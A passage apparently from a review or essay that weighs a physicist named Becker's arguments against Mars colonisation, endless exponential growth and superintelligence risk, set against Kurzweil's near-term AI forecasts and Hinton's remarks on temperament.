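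Becker is a physicist, and his arguments from physics are much stronger. He argues that Mars is a hopeless refuge because it has too little air and too much radiation, and that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. He also insists that exponential growth always ends. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. If our use grew 3% a year, we would need the Sun's entire output in roughly a thousand years. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because even at the speed of light, the volume we could reach would grow only as the cube of the time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth.

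These objections to the forecasts themselves succeed against the "forever" in Becker's title, but they are much weaker against predictions for the next twenty years. Kurzweil already accepts that growth in computing will hit a wall in the twenty-second century, and a limit a thousand years away wouldn't prevent human-level AI in 2029 or brain implants in 2045. Becker also dismisses the danger from superintelligence as imaginary. That is a judgement about what machines will be able to do, so his account of why billionaires like the idea can't support it.

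Skeptics can have motives for their beliefs too. Fisher and Severini quote Geoffrey Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and his remark that he is "mildly depressed". Someone who has built a career on the present order, or who finds talk of godlike machines embarrassing, has a reason to believe that nothing so strange will happen.
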